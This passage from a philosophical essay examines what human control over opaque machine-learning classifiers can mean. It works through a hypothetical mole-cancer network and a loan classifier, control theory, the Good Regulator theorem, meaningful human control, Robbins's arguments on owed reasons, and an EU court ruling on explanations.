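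Experts are also easier to correct than networks. Carlson could circle the right spot on a picture even though his profession had never put the difference in a diagram, and one minute of reading taught novices most of what he knew about those pictures. Designers cannot correct the mole network with written instructions. To stop it from using the lamps, they would have to collect new photographs or alter the old ones, retrain it and check that it had not learned another shortcut. But it does not tire, so they can test it on a million photographs, and it does not invent flattering explanations for its choices. Some clinicians have also learned to see a feature that a network found first.

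Another concern is scale. Zerilli and colleagues rightly reply that some people's decisions reach just as far as an algorithm's, since a supreme court binds a whole country. But copies of an algorithm also share its errors. If two sexers each misjudge 2 birds in 100, independently of each other, both will misjudge the same bird only about 4 times in 10,000, whereas a second copy of the mole network repeats every mistake of the first. Real experts fall somewhere in between, since all five professionals went wrong on the same picture.

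In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) see people's tacit skill as a way to supervise opaque machines. If a system flags a man as a threat, a guard who looks at the video can see that the man is unarmed and do nothing. They add that such judgment cannot be reduced to rules, because otherwise programmers would probably have built it into the machines already. Chick sexing shows why that inference is risky, since people kept treating it as a mystery when a minute's reading could teach much of it. The guard is also useful only because he can see the right answer for himself, whereas a dermatologist looking at a photograph cannot see whether the cells are cancerous.

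### What is left of the third premise

The hatcheries show that people can control sorting without being able to state its criterion, so the third premise is not true of all sorting. A weaker version is defensible, which is that people who cannot state the criterion need some other way to know when the sorting is likely to go wrong. Hatchery managers could check the sorting against opened birds, and they knew from a lifetime's experience how people see and make mistakes. The designers of the mole network can check its results against biopsies, but this will not reveal that the network relies on the yellow lamps if every test photograph came from the same hospital.

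## What control over a classifier could mean

A hatchery manager who fires careless sexers controls the sorting of her chicks, a pilot controls a plane, and a man who keeps his temper controls himself, each in a different sense. The third premise of the case against the designers is that whoever cannot state a system's criterion does not control the sorting. This may be true of some kinds of control and false of others.

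### Steering

In control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, controlling a system means choosing inputs that bring it into a desired state. Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced two properties that help determine whether this is possible. A system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target state, some finite series of inputs takes it from one to the other. It is observable if someone who knows its equations and its inputs can work out the starting state from a finite record of its outputs.

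Take a trolley on a straight, frictionless track. Two numbers describe its state, the position *p* in metres and the speed *v* in metres per second. Once a second the driver gives it a push *u*, which changes the speed:

next *p* = *p* + *v*

next *v* = *v* + *u*

After two pushes, *u*₁ and *u*₂, the trolley is at *p* + 2*v* + *u*₁ and its speed is *v* + *u*₁ + *u*₂. A driver who wants it at position *p*\* with speed *v*\* therefore needs these pushes:

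*u*₁ = *p*\* − *p* − 2*v*

*u*₂ = *v*\* − *v* − *u*₁

The equations always have a solution, so the trolley is controllable. To move it from rest at 0 metres to rest at 10 metres, the driver pushes with 10 and then with −10.

Suppose the track runs through a dark tunnel and the only instrument is a speedometer. If the trolley starts at 3 metres instead of 0, the same two pushes take it to 13 metres, and the speedometer shows 0, 10 and 0 in both cases. No other series of pushes would reveal the starting position, because position never affects speed. The trolley is controllable but not observable. The right pushes exist, but the driver cannot choose them because the formula for *u*₁ contains the unknown position *p*.

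The trolley can also be observable but not controllable. Suppose someone paints distance marks on the tunnel wall, and then the motor fails. If the driver passes the 4-metre mark and is at 6 metres a second later, she knows that she started at 4 metres with a speed of 2 metres per second, but she cannot change how the trolley moves.

If the state of the mole network is its list of weights, the designers have both properties, because they can overwrite and read every weight. This helps them little, since they don't know which values to write.

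A more useful comparison treats the learned criterion as the hidden state and the test results as the instrument's readings. On photographs from a single hospital, a network that responds to yellow lamps and one that responds to ragged outlines may give the same results, just as the trolley gives the same speeds whether it starts from 0 or from 3 metres. The designers need photographs of moles under other lamps to tell the two networks apart, as the driver needs marks on the wall to tell where the trolley is. They can then retrain and retest the network until it stays accurate under those lamps too, without ever putting into words what it responds to.

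Steering therefore requires feedback that distinguishes the states that matter, but it doesn't require being able to state the criterion. The designers still steer much more clumsily than the driver, who can calculate her pushes from two short equations. They have no formula for calculating how many new photographs to add or what the retrained network will respond to instead.

### Whether a good regulator needs a model

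A well-known theorem seems to support the third premise. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that regulating anything well requires making a model of it. If designers need a model of their network to regulate it, perhaps they also need to know its criterion. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* counts more than 1,700 citations of the 1970 paper and says that people dispute whether that paper shows what its title claims.

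The theorem concerns an outcome that depends on what both a system and a regulator do. Conant and Ashby define regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter. It is zero if the same thing always happens and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

Suppose a heater raises a greenhouse's temperature by 10 degrees. Without heating, the greenhouse is 10 degrees on cold nights and 20 on mild ones. A regulator that heats only on cold nights keeps it at 20 degrees every night, so the temperature's entropy is zero.

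The proof starts by supposing that the best possible regulator sometimes takes different actions in the same state, and that these lead to different outcomes. The regulator could then take the action with the more common outcome a little more often. This would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator was not the best possible. In any given state, then, all the actions of an optimal regulator must lead to the same outcome, though the actions themselves may differ. If the greenhouse has two identical heaters, the regulator might choose between them at random, but it would lose nothing by always using the first.

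Without such coin tosses, the state of the system fully determines what the regulator does. In symbols, *R* = *h*(*S*), where *R* is the regulator's action, *S* is the state and *h* is a mapping from states to actions. This is all that "model" means in the theorem. Conant and Ashby concede that the regulator that tosses coins does equally well without being a model, though they call such regulators unnecessarily complex. The "every" in their title is therefore too strong, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*.

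Critics object even more to the word "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that only copied the system's state would count as a model. He also notes that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of that state, which the driver in the tunnel lacks. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green sloped so that every ball rolls into the hole. A putter stuck at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and because its angle is a constant function of the hole's location, it counts as a model of that location. Thobani adds that low entropy need not be good, since a regulator that kept the greenhouse at a steady 40 degrees and killed every plant would satisfy the definition.

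Control theorists have a related but stricter principle than the theorem, the internal model principle, which Wonham (2018) asserts for a very general class of systems. It requires different states of the outside world to correspond to different states of the controller, so a stuck putter would fail. But Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring meets this requirement, because its length varies with the height of the ground under the wheel. In his view, a real model must make predictions about what it represents, and an agent must be able to use those predictions.

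These objections are decisive against the third premise. A designer who retrains the mole network whenever its error rate passes 5 per cent acts as a function of the error rate, so she resembles the regulator in the theorem, but she still does not know that the network responds to lamps. Conant and Ashby themselves allow that a model may have developed as someone improved the regulator, without anyone intending to build it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) sets the theorem aside for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

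Wentworth's repaired version comes closer to supporting the premise. His regulator receives information in two stages and must store what it needs from the first. It may face many different decision problems, depending on the later information. An optimal regulator that stores as little as possible must keep exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it learned in the first stage.

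A clinic's engineer may be in a similar position. She tests the network in January and keeps a short report. In June someone may ask her whether to buy a new camera, open a branch abroad or lower the threshold. To answer every such question as well as possible, she would have to keep all the information from the tests that bears on any of them, including any sign that the lamps matter. This is a good reason to want more than an error rate. But the stored model consists of probabilities, and the theorem does not require that anyone be able to state the criterion in words.

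Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem in another way. They call an agent a good regulator if it and its environment can start in an acceptable state and stay in acceptable states from then on. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensors respond. However, the observer supplies part of this model, and the model may be trivial. An observer could therefore correctly say that the designer who watches the error rate has a model in this sense, even if she doesn't know the criterion.

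### Overruling an output

A doctor or a bank clerk usually deals with one output at a time. She has some control over it if she can accept, challenge or overrule it, and laws on human oversight often rely on such powers. She can use them without knowing the classifier's criterion. For example, a dermatologist who disagrees with the mole network can order a biopsy whatever the network responds to.

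A reviewer who can overrule the network also needs grounds for disagreeing with it. In the hypothetical test set described earlier, the network flagged 40 cancers and 60 benign moles at a threshold of 0.5. If a reviewer without such grounds dismisses ten of these flags at random, she will on average dismiss four cancers and six benign moles. The remaining flags are then no more reliable than before, and four more patients go untreated. A reviewer with the same authority who can recognise harmless moles might dismiss ten benign ones and no cancers, which would make the remaining flags more reliable.

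Robbins illustrates the first reviewer's position with the case of the architect Eyal Weizman, who lost his permission to travel to the United States without a visa after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. According to Robbins, the analyst who dealt with Weizman did not know why the algorithm had flagged him, and would have needed 15 years of detailed travel history to find out whether he was a threat. Weizman could therefore challenge the decision only by giving up his own privacy and that of other people. Even if the analyst had the authority to overrule the flag, they had no basis for doing so.

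Independent evidence about Weizman could have given the analyst grounds even if he didn't know the algorithm's criterion. Robbins explains that such evidence is often missing because an agency uses the algorithm to find patterns that people overlook. A reviewer who sees nothing alarming in the file therefore hasn't learned that the algorithm is wrong. A bank clerk who would have approved an applicant the network refused is in the same position. The network may have detected something she missed, or it may have reacted to the applicant's address. Unless someone can tell her which, she will probably defer to the network or overrule it on a hunch.

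Some reviewers lack control for reasons unrelated to opacity. Robbins cites research in which drivers of partly automated cars needed 8 to 15 seconds on average to understand the traffic after the car signaled them to take over. A perfect statement of the car's criterion would not help a driver who has one second to brake.

So a person can overrule a classifier only if they have independent grounds or access to the classifier's grounds, and enough time to use them. When the classifier's criterion can't be stated, its grounds are unavailable, which matters more to the bank clerk than to the dermatologist, who has biopsies.

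### Guidance control

Philosophers have studied control mostly in connection with moral responsibility. People do not choose their genes or upbringing, and some philosophers doubt that anyone could have acted otherwise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that a person can still have the kind of control that responsibility requires, which they called guidance control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises it as two conditions on the mechanism that leads to a person's action.

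The mechanism must be moderately reasons-responsive, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances it leads the person to recognise strong reasons for or against acting and to act accordingly. Someone with agoraphobia may see that a stranger in the street needs help and that going out carries no serious risk, and still be unable to leave the house. In that case, the mechanism does not respond to a reason she recognises.

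The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which excludes people who act because of brainwashing or manipulation. To make a mechanism her own, a person must take responsibility for it. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for them, and she must base both beliefs on appropriate evidence.

Neither condition requires her to know how the mechanism works. A dermatologist who cannot say what makes a mole look suspicious may still respond to good reasons and accept that her patients will hold her to account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter. This person cannot predict the toss, but knows that they are relying on chance and that they cannot blame the coin for the result.

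A clinic that chooses to rely on the mole network does not own the network's decisions in the way that someone who chooses to toss a coin owns the result. The coin-tosser understands the most important fact about her method, that it ignores the merits of the case. The network's designers may believe that it examines moles when it is actually responding to lamps. They can take responsibility for its decisions by accepting blame, while being badly mistaken about what they have taken responsibility for.

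### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and governments wanted people to stay in control of such weapons and morally responsible for what they do, but nobody had a detailed theory of what this required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed one by extending guidance control from a single person's mind to a system of people and machines. They also wanted to prevent a responsibility gap, where a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

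They propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** A decision-making system must respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate people from the effects.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must meet two requirements. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system is capable of and what effects its use could have in the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

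Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain tracking with an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. They apply this to a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results but relied only on snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. To track the right property, it would have to recognise wolves and huskies in many different settings, with and without snow.

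The mole network that responds to lamps fails in the same way, since the same mole would get a different result under white light. It fails because of the criterion it learned, not because its designers cannot state that criterion. If they knew all about the lamps and used the network anyway, it would track cancer no better. A network that responded reliably to signs of cancer under every lamp and camera could pass, even if those signs had no name.

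The words "demonstrably and verifiably" complicate this. To show that the network tracks cancer, the designers must test it in varied circumstances, and they cannot vary everything. A designer who suspects that the network is responding to the lamps will vary them, but one who has no idea what it responds to has to guess what to vary. Being able to state the criterion therefore helps designers verify tracking, though a wide range of tests may be enough without it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept probabilistic systems and say that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for reliability.

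Control in this sense does not guarantee good behaviour. If a commander wants to carry out an unlawful attack and so knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon tracks his reasons even though they are bad. Likewise, a bank that deliberately chose a loan classifier to exclude poor neighbourhoods would be in control of it, and culpable because of that control.

Control can also fail when some people understand a system and others accept responsibility for it, but nobody does both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody satisfies both parts of tracing. The same could easily happen in a clinic if the engineers know that all the photographs came from one hospital but the head of the clinic, who will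 have to answer to the patients, does not. Telling the head of the clinic would fix the problem, even if nobody discovered the classifier's criterion.

### Typical behaviour or inner logic

Tracing requires someone to understand the system's capabilities. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether that person only needs to know how the system typically behaves or needs expert knowledge of its inner logic. Kozlovski says the framework is deliberately vague about this so that people can adapt it to different uses.

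For opaque classifiers, the dispute depends on whether tracing requires knowledge of a system's typical behaviour or of its inner logic. A lead designer may know how many cancers the mole network detects at each threshold, where the photographs came from and whom the patients will blame if it fails, but be unable to say what the network responds to. She satisfies the tracing condition if knowledge of typical behaviour is enough, and the third premise is then false for this kind of control. If tracing requires knowledge of inner logic, she doesn't satisfy it and the premise is true.

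The formal definition supports the first reading, since it refers to capabilities and effects but not to internal workings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss pilots, who in a split-second emergency normally defer to a system that steers planes away from one another. A pilot must check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do, but nobody expects him to understand every component. In a later work that Kozlovski quotes, Santoni de Sio says that being able to explain an algorithm is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps.

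But the pilot is an imperfect precedent, because he relies on engineers who may well understand what he does not. With the mole network, nobody further up the chain knows the criterion either. Some of the framework's own wording also suggests that inner logic matters. When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive tracing from ownership, they say an agent must "properly understand and endorse" the mechanism behind her action, which is more than the original condition of taking responsibility seemed to demand.

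Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, restate tracing as a need for "proper moral and technical understanding". They say a person would lack this understanding of a mercury thermometer if they knew nothing about mercury expanding and contracting, which is how the thermometer works internally. But their next example is someone who supervises an automated vehicle without understanding traffic rules, and this person's ignorance is about the road rather than the software.

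Kozlovski discusses a hiring case from Baum and colleagues, in which a manager named Herbert has the final say over appointments. A decision support system advises him to reject an applicant named April, and he does. The system is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good reason to think it fair. Baum and colleagues hold that a person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know it under the relevant descriptions. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her, so on their view he is not directly responsible for the discrimination. Kozlovski adds that Herbert cannot answer for it either, because he only passes on the system's verdict.

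Herbert lacks some knowledge that he needs, but it may not be knowledge of the system's inner logic. A table of rejection rates by race and sex describes only the system's typical behaviour, but he could have learned from it that following the system's advice meant discriminating. He could not have learned from it whether bias decided April's own case, which is what she is complaining about.

Both of Kozlovski's options are hard to accept as they stand. Knowing a system's typical behaviour is not enough, because tracing also covers the effects the system could have. The designers of the network that sorted by lamps knew its typical behaviour well but did not know what would happen when the clinic changed its lamps. Requiring knowledge of the system's inner logic is too weak a demand if reading the weights counts as such knowledge, and too vague if it doesn't.

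A more plausible requirement lies between knowing the system's behaviour and knowing its criterion. It is to know how the behaviour changes when circumstances change. Suppose the designers photograph the same 200 moles under both kinds of lamp, and the network flags 180 of them under yellow light and 20 under white. In learning this about the network's behaviour, they also learn most of its criterion, so the two kinds of knowledge overlap. The more circumstances people have tested, the more of the criterion they know, even if they have no word for it.

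On this reading, tracing can still hold when the designers cannot state the criterion, but there is a risk that some circumstance nobody thought to test will change how the network sorts. The lead designer can reduce that risk by testing the network with different lamps, cameras and skin colours, and she can keep comparing its results with biopsies after the clinic starts using it. How much risk is compatible with control depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how soon someone would notice it.

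Even a system that stated its reasons could leave unexplained why they outweighed competing ones. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear "because of the creaminess of the banana". Creaminess favours the banana, but the pear has its own merits, and the answer does not explain why creaminess outweighs them. If a loan classifier disclosed that it had refused an applicant because of her debts, a manager might still want to know why the debts outweighed her long record of repayment.

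### Whose control, and over what

Most of these notions concern a designer or an operator. Robbins points out that governments and the people subject to a classifier may also need control, and may need it over different things, such as the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the situations in which anyone may use the system. A person can have one of these kinds of control without the others.

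Designers control the training data even when they cannot state the resulting criterion. Operators benefit if the designers tell them about the data. Robbins cites a count in which only ten of 2,436 skin images with recorded skin colour showed darker skin. A doctor who knew that a network had learned from such images could give less weight to its output for a dark-skinned patient, even without knowing what the network responds to.

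Controlling the inputs can achieve even more. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend that designers explicitly define the morally significant situations in which a system should operate and keep it within them. A clinic could use the mole network only with one camera and one kind of lamp. If the network sorted moles by lamp, it would then flag nearly every mole or nearly none, and the staff would soon notice. Withholding addresses from the loan classifier would achieve less, because of the proxies mentioned earlier.

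A government can forbid banks to use opaque classifiers for loans, or require tests before a clinic may use one. To do either, it needs to know the risks of that type of system, but not the criterion any particular network has learned.

Applicants and patients, unlike designers, have no test data and cannot retrain the classifier. Robbins writes that when he cycles, he tries to catch a driver's eye and changes course if he can't. He can't use eye contact to tell whether a driverless car has detected him, so he has less control over his safety. A loan applicant has a similar problem. Under the bank's written rule, an applicant refused only because of a debt could pay it off and qualify. If the bank uses an opaque network instead, paying off the debt may make no difference, so the unstatable criterion removes most of the control she had.

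A patient with a suspicious mole has less need of this kind of control. She wants a correct diagnosis, which a biopsy can provide, rather than a way to change her mole so that the network will call it benign.

| Notion of control | What it requires | Does an unstatable criterion defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Inputs that can change the system, and feedback that separates the states that matter | No, but designers must proceed by trial and error |
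| Good regulation | For the simplest optimal regulators, actions that depend only on the system's state | No; the "model" in the theorem can be trivial |
| Power to overrule an output | Authority, time, and grounds for disagreeing | Only where the reviewer has no independent grounds, as with many refused loans |
| Guidance control | A mechanism that responds to reasons and that the agent has made her own | No, though she may be mistaken about what she has taken responsibility for |
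| Tracking | Verifiable responsiveness to the relevant human moral reasons | No, but it makes verification harder |
| Tracing, if typical behaviour is enough | Someone who knows how the system usually behaves and accepts responsibility for it | No |
| Tracing, if behaviour under changed circumstances matters | Someone who also knows when the sorting is likely to change | Not necessarily; it depends on how widely people have tested the system and on the cost of mistakes |
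| Tracing, if inner logic is necessary | Someone who also understands why the system sorts as it does | Yes |
| An applicant's control over her own prospects | Knowledge of what she could change to get a different result | Yes, for the most part |

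## Decisions for which reasons are owed

When an opaque network refuses someone a loan, she may feel that the bank owes her a reason and that nobody there can give her one. Robbins bases his case against opaque classifiers on this complaint. If he is right, a narrower version of the third premise is true, namely that people who cannot state a classifier's criterion lose control when they use it for decisions they have to justify.

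### Robbins's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Some decisions require a justification.
2. A justification consists of considerations that a person can judge to be good or bad.
3. Nobody knows which considerations a learned classifier used.
4. So people who use one for such a decision give up control over what counts as a good reason for it.

The first step concerns decisions, whether people or machines make them. Robbins demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. He thinks requiring AI to be "explicable" in general is as silly as requiring it of children. The need for an explanation depends on whether the decision can harm someone, and he counts a violation of rights as harm. A Go program's moves need no explanation. Neither does a program's decision to lock a bank card after an odd purchase, because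 the customer can confirm that she made the purchase.

The second step rules out several explanations people might offer. If a father asks his daughter why she hit her brother, "I raised my right arm and moved it forward" only describes how she did it, while "he took my favourite stuffed animal" gives a reason he can judge. A good record is not a reason either. Being the best surgeon in the world does not explain why a surgeon left a sponge inside a patient. Even a correct decision can rest on a bad reason. If someone picks a strong chess move because it makes the board look balanced, nobody should take her advice on the next move. Similarly, Robbins holds that if a program flags a man as dangerous because of his race, the label is unjustified even if he is dangerous.

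The third step is the second premise of the case against the designers, with "state" meaning "state in terms that someone could judge".

Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, explains the last step with the word "suspicious", which philosophers call a thick evaluative term because it both describes a person and condemns him. A neighbour who uses the word may mean that a man is loitering alone in a ski mask. If she applies it to every Black stranger, other people can find this out and hold her to account. When a network applies the label, nobody knows which facts about the person led to it. Robbins would let a machine report that someone is "loitering" and "solitary", which people can check, and leave a person to decide whether that is suspicious. In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), he extends this to all evaluative outputs and adds that nobody can measure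 how well a machine evaluates.

Choosing the labels does not give people full control over what counts as a good reason. A bank that trains its network on repayment has decided that repayment matters, but it has not decided that living on a certain street should count against an applicant, and the network may still treat it that way. The fourth step is about this second kind of decision, so the fact that people choose the labels does not refute it.

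### Why the mole classifier is exempt

Robbins gave two reasons in 2019 for exempting the mole classifier. First, a dermatologist judges a mole by looking at it, and nobody requires her to explain what she saw, so it would be odd to require more of a network that does better. Second, if the network flags a mole, the only consequence is a biopsy. By 2025 his main reason was that the biopsy can show whether the network was right, whereas nothing comparable can show that a bank was right to refuse a loan.

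Medicine also has a tradition of accepting good results in place of explanations. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) discusses Alex London's point that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it works. Buijsman replies that a doctor can still say why she prescribed it, for instance because it helped similar patients in trials. That seems right, but a doctor using the mole classifier can also give a good reason for a biopsy, namely that the network flagged the mole and a third of the moles it flags are cancerous. A lender who says only that the network refused the applicant and is usually right gives a much worse reason, because the applicant learns nothing from it about her own case.

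However, biopsies may not reveal the cancers that the network misses, because doctors cut out the moles it flags but may leave the others alone. In the hypothetical test set described earlier, the network missed 10 of the 50 cancers at a threshold of 0.5. In a clinic, nobody would biopsy those ten moles based on the network's output, so nobody would discover the mistakes until the patients became ill.

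Robbins considers a similar problem with a program that detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls. It detected 93 per cent of cases, against 73 per cent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that the program cannot do harm, since when it misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without it. He adds in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one. This worry is just as serious for moles. If a dermatologist would have cut out a mole but leaves it because the network classifies it as benign, the network has made the patient worse off.

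The exemption can still hold if the clinic checks a sample of the moles that the network doesn't flag. But a bank could similarly refuse 1,000 applicants, then pick 50 of them at random and lend to them. If 45 repay, the network is far too strict. The bank could then measure its mistakes, at some cost, and its refusals would be partly verifiable.

An applicant whom the network refused because of her street would still have a complaint, even if people on that street did repay less often. So classifying moles and deciding on loans can't differ only in whether the outputs can be checked. The first two steps of the argument explain the difference better: the bank owes the applicant a good reason as well as an accurate forecast.

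### The catch-22

Many people who share these worries conclude that engineers should make AI explainable. Robbins thinks this would be self-defeating. He names his objection after Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, in which a pilot can stop flying missions only if he is insane and asks to stop, but asking proves that he is sane.

A bank might spend millions on a loan classifier that explains its outputs. The classifier might refuse one applicant because he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, and accept another because she has little debt compared with her savings and a high income compared with her rent. A bank employee could see that the first explanation is terrible and the second is fine, but only because she already knows which considerations are acceptable. Robbins says the bank could then write those considerations into an ordinary program and do without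 machine learning.

The reasoning depends on three claims. An explanation is useful only to someone who can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. Anyone who can do that has a list of the acceptable ones, and anyone with the list can write the rule.

Buijsman argues that people can judge reasons without being able to write rules. They can tell whether someone has identified a cat on the right basis, or whether a driver braked for a good reason, but they cannot write down rules for recognising cats or driving.

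Robbins thinks nobody needs an explanation when they can look at the picture, so cats are not the best example against him. One of his own examples makes the same point about a decision that does need reasons. He imagines a police officer who tells a judge that an offender is "high-risk". The judge may accept the label if the offender threatened further violence in custody, but should reject it if the officer's reason is that the offender has dark skin and looks menacing. She can reject that reason without a complete list of what makes someone dangerous, because she only has to recognise that this one reason is bad.

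The last claim, that a list is enough to write the rule, is also doubtful. Suppose a bank's managers agree that income, monthly debt payments and missed payments are acceptable considerations, and that nothing else is. They still don't know how much each should count. They could let a computer learn the weights from past loans, and might get a rule like this, with all amounts in euros per month:

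score = income − (2 × debt payments) − (500 × missed payments)

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 2,500. An applicant who earns 3,500 euros a month and pays 200 a month on a car loan scores 3,100 and gets the loan, although the earlier hand-written rule would have refused her. If she had also missed two payments, she would score 2,100 and be refused. The managers could not have produced the numbers 2 and 500 from their list, but they can judge them. They might think it harsh that one missed payment counts as much as 500 euros of monthly income, and change the 500.

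So a bank that knows which considerations are acceptable may still find machine learning useful, provided the result is a rule people can state. Robbins can accept this with little change to his position. By 2025 he was recommending against black-box models wherever people need to interpret the results, which leaves room for a simple learned rule. The catch-22 is then an argument against explanations for opaque networks, but not against all machine learning.

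### What a stated rule may cost

A simple rule may also be less accurate than a network. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, concede this about interpretable models, those simple enough for people to understand directly. They would still rather face the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability openly than rely on explanations added to an opaque model.

Robbins considers a network that uses a feature nobody had thought of. A diagnostic network might respond to a very specific eye colour, for example. A doctor could not tell whether this was an acceptable reason, so it would not justify the diagnosis, but researchers could test whether the colour was associated with the disease. If it was, doctors could use it themselves or write it into a program. This works because people can name and measure an eye colour. It may not work for a pattern spread over thousands of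 pixels, and hand-chosen features can perform worse than learned ones, as researchers have found with photographs of the retina.

The choice is therefore harder than the catch-22 suggests. Suppose that a stated rule wrongly refuses 100 people who would have repaid their loans, while an opaque network wrongly refuses only 70. With the network, 30 more people get loans they deserve, but the 70 it wrongly refuses lose any chance of learning why. Robbins would presumably say that the bank owes those 70 people reasons, even if the network is more accurate about others. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, treats making machine learning explicable as a prima facie duty, one that a stronger duty can outweigh. On that view, a large enough gain in accuracy might justify using the network, though 30 loans hardly seem enough.

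### Whether the bad reason would show

The judge in Robbins's example could reject the officer's reason because he told her what it was. Robbins would probably answer Buijsman that an explanation of a network may not reveal the network's reason to her. In 2025 he compared such explanations to translations from a language that nobody can read. If someone translates a German sentence as "have a nice day", a listener who knows no German can't tell whether the translation is any good. He also compared them to an outside committee's account of why a hiring committee chose a candidate, when the outsiders have seen only the applications and the result.

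He also doubts that people would recognise a network's bad reasons. A bank employee who knew the city would recognise an address as a proxy for race, but not some combination of shopping habits and payment dates. She could reject every reason she recognised as bad and still approve decisions that rested on race.

This is a better argument than the catch-22, because it doesn't assume that anyone who can judge reasons can also write the rule. But it depends on how good explanations are, which people can investigate. Designers are slightly better off than the listener with the German sentence, because if an explanation names the address, they can change the address and run the network again. They cannot try every combination of inputs this way, so Robbins's worry about hidden proxies remains.

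### Good reasons after the event

Perhaps a bank can justify refusing an application without knowing why its network refused it. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) takes roughly this line, separating motivating reasons, which someone actually acted on, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. It argues that explanations need motivating reasons, which the methods for explaining AI cannot supply, but justifications need only normative ones. It concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if they can't explain it.

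This view is attractive in the case of moles. If a mole is ragged and growing, the dermatologist has good reason to remove it, whatever the network responded to. Robbins himself grants that a decision may be justified by reasons that played no part in producing it.

Loans are more difficult. Suppose the network refuses a woman because of her address, and an employee then notices that her debts are high. High debts are a good reason to refuse someone, but if the network accepts people from richer streets who have the same debts, the bank is treating her worse because of where she lives, and her debts are only an excuse. The bank needs to know what made the difference between her and the people it accepted, so it needs the network's actual reasons, or at least something close to them.

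Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, suggests another substitute. Where people cannot understand how a system reached an output, they should at least be able to challenge it. One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely offenders are to reoffend. Its maker kept the formula secret, but journalists could still challenge the scores by comparing them with what people went on to do. Among people who did not reoffend, they found that African Americans were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk.

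An individual defendant, however, is in a weaker position than the journalists. Walmsley notes that some defendants could not cross-examine the program as they could have a human witness. A defendant who knows only that the program is often wrong about people like him can't show that it is wrong about him. He may need the reasons for its output in his own case to do that.

### An explanation the applicant can use

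The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people contest important decisions that a company makes about them by purely automatic means, and ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". When Robbins wrote about the catch-22 in 2019, legal scholars still disagreed about whether the right to this information amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

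The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. A credit agency had assessed her automatically and concluded that she could not afford it. The agency claimed that its method was a trade secret and told her only that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. Yet the score it showed her indicated very good credit.

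An Austrian court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. He wanted CK to receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

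The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to someone's data, in a form that is short and easy to understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation satisfies this duty. In effect, the Court ruled that a complete statement the applicant can't use, such as a network's printed weights, is not an explanation. It added that the complexity of a company's calculations does not excuse it from the duty.

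The Court added that a national court could, for example, find it sufficient for the company to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank with an opaque network can often do this. Suppose the bank rejects a woman who earns 2,800 euros a month. It can change her income on the form to 3,100 and run the network again. If the network now accepts her, the bank can truthfully say that she would have got the loan with another 300 euros a month, even if nobody at the bank knows the network's general criterion.

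But the bank could mislead her with a true answer. The network might also have accepted her with the same income if she had lived across town, and the bank may prefer to mention only the income. The words "actually applied" give her grounds to object, because the network also used her address. But she would first have to suspect this, and a bank that hasn't tested the network with different addresses may not know it either.

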